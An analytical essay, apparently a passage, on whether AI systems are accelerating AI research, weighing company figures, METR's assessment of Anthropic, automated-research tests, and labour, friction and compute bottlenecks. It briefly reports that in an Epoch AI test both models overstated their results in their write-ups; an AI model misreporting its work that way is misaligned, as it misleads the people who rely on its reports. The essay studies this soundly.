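Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make a self-sustaining acceleration less likely but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and compute does not grow very much in that time. In his made-up example, which uses a longer interval, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with three times as many in 2026. The old recipe would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new recipe looks about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead ran the new recipe with only 10^25 operations, the old one would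 need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so correcting for scale modestly reduces the gain, to 2.5. Davidson's argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures.

### What AI companies report about their own work

AI systems now do a large share of the work that produces these gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

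An eightfold rise in code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Making code easier to produce also encourages people to write things they would previously have skipped, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed fixes. These are useful but usually less valuable than the work people would have done first.

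Writing code is also only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half planning, discussing and reading results, and each piece of code needs as much of this other work as before. Even if writing code took no time, the engineer could produce only twice as much. This point comes from a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise in code output means that either the other work has become faster too, or much of the extra code has had less thought put into it.

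Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The argument depends on how quickly the models themselves improve. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Lorica's summary of the public findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI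 assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace would currently take about ten times as much research labour, though she calls the number very uncertain. Capability also depends on training compute, so if that grows as before, recipes have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better recipes takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. She works at METR but did not take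 part in the assessment.

By the same reasoning, engineers can get more done without AI progress speeding up much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, The News International carried an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.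 His remark may reflect a change over those weeks, but unlike the October finding, it came without measurements.

None of these companies has run the controlled test that the argument calls for. Their compute keeps growing and people keep supplying ideas, so a rising pace can't show what AI would achieve alone. But if METR is right, Anthropic's pace doubled rather than stalled while its interpretability team was giving up on a complete account of its models.

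### Tests with a score and tests without one

In controlled tests, AI agents working by themselves do best when a program can score each attempt. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model, without breaking the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the comparison between models is more informative than the factor of 52.

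Agents have also succeeded with less direction. Anthropic gave a team of them an open problem in AI safety, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The aim is to close as much as possible of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

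In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' proposals were scored on public tests. Their best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers could submit only once, so part of the agents' advantage may have come from being able to try again.

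In that study, giving the agents the human researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results. So a shortage of ideas apparently did not limit the agents on problems with a good measure of success.

Agents do much worse at inventing something new. In October 2026, Epoch AI described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

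Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two good unpublished papers. The papers' original authors judged the results. The agents completed all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model working with different tools failed in the same way.

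Two questions and one training method are a small sample, but they cover a kind of work that most tests leave out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the usual evaluations consist of narrow tasks with easily checked results, which are the tasks where agents have improved most.

### What the failed agents were missing

These agents are unlikely to have failed because they can't see their own workings. The human researchers who invented the training method and answered the two research questions succeeded even though they knew nothing about their own neurons and could not read the weights of the models they were studying. Mechanistic understanding might have helped both the agents and the researchers, but both lacked it, so its absence can't explain the difference in their results.

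The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but their failures seem to come from poor research judgement. They didn't have a good idea of which experiment would settle the question, or couldn't recognise a weak result.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well models judge what to do next in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

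The models are still well behind a good researcher at their best, though ordinary training noticeably improved their judgement in five months. Their weights remained opaque throughout, which suggests that opacity was not the cause of their poor judgement.

The overstated write-ups are the best evidence that self-knowledge plays some part. An agent that knew it tended to exaggerate could check its claims more carefully. But it could learn this by comparing its past reports with what turned out to be true, which would give it knowledge of its habits rather than its mechanisms. Liu and van der Schaar recommend this kind of self-knowledge. Neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues compared agents that had interpretability tools with agents that had better training in experiment design, so the evidence that opacity is not the cause is strong but indirect.

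### Friction as an explanation for a slowdown

AI-driven progress could still slow for reasons unrelated to self-understanding. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that models are improving themselves but that the process loses too much along the way to take off. He describes three sources of loss.

Agents can optimise a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also recalls that an earlier wave of excitement about automated design, during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022, never changed his own job.

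Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people could think of useful tasks for 300 every day. Copies of the same model also tend to repeat one another's ideas. Lambert illustrates the diminishing returns with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole job becomes faster by

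1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. Anthropic has already met this problem, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it and review has become a bottleneck.

Lambert's third source of loss is competition for money and chips. People decide who gets the resources for a large training run, and he doubts that companies will give billions of dollars of compute to AI systems working alone.

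All of these frictions would remain even if an AI could read its own weights. Lambert also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder they find further progress. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that understanding would remove the obstacle.

Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential. With linear progress, each year adds as much as the last, so there is neither an explosion nor a stall.

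Anthropic doubts that the remaining human work will slow progress much. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. But if two ideas account for most of the efficiency gains up to 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, automating routine work could leave the main source of progress unautomated. Lambert similarly worries that AI will make the field very good at small improvements without producing the next big idea.

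METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is evidence against a strong version of Lambert's view, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Compute as the bottleneck

New ideas need testing, and testing uses compute that extra AI researchers do not bring with them. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

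labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where compute means only what researchers use for experiments. The table shows what the equation implies.

| Research labour | Compute for experiments | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | unchanged | 3.5 times as fast |
| 100 times as much | unchanged | 12.6 times as fast |
| 10 times as much | 2 times as much | 4.8 times as fast |
| 10 times as much | 10 times as much | 10 times as fast |

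If research labour grows but compute for experiments does not, each extra researcher speeds up progress by less than the one before. A company whose AI suddenly did ten times as much research would have a strong reason to buy more of that compute. Tadepalli argues that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli infers its growth from the company's incentives, so actual spending figures could change his answer considerably.

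The equation also assumes that labour can partly replace compute. If every idea needed a test of fixed size and the chips were already fully used, more AI researchers would add nothing. In practice, better researchers waste fewer experiments, and scaling laws let small runs replace some of the large ones. A hundred times as much labour still has limited value if the decisive test is a training run that takes weeks.

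A lack of understanding could do the most harm by increasing the need for compute, because researchers have to use it to test changes they can't rule out on paper. That makes a shortage of chips more serious and gives AI companies a reason to pay for interpretability research. Unlike the original argument, this account predicts that if progress slowed, more compute would restart it, even if nobody understood the weights any better.
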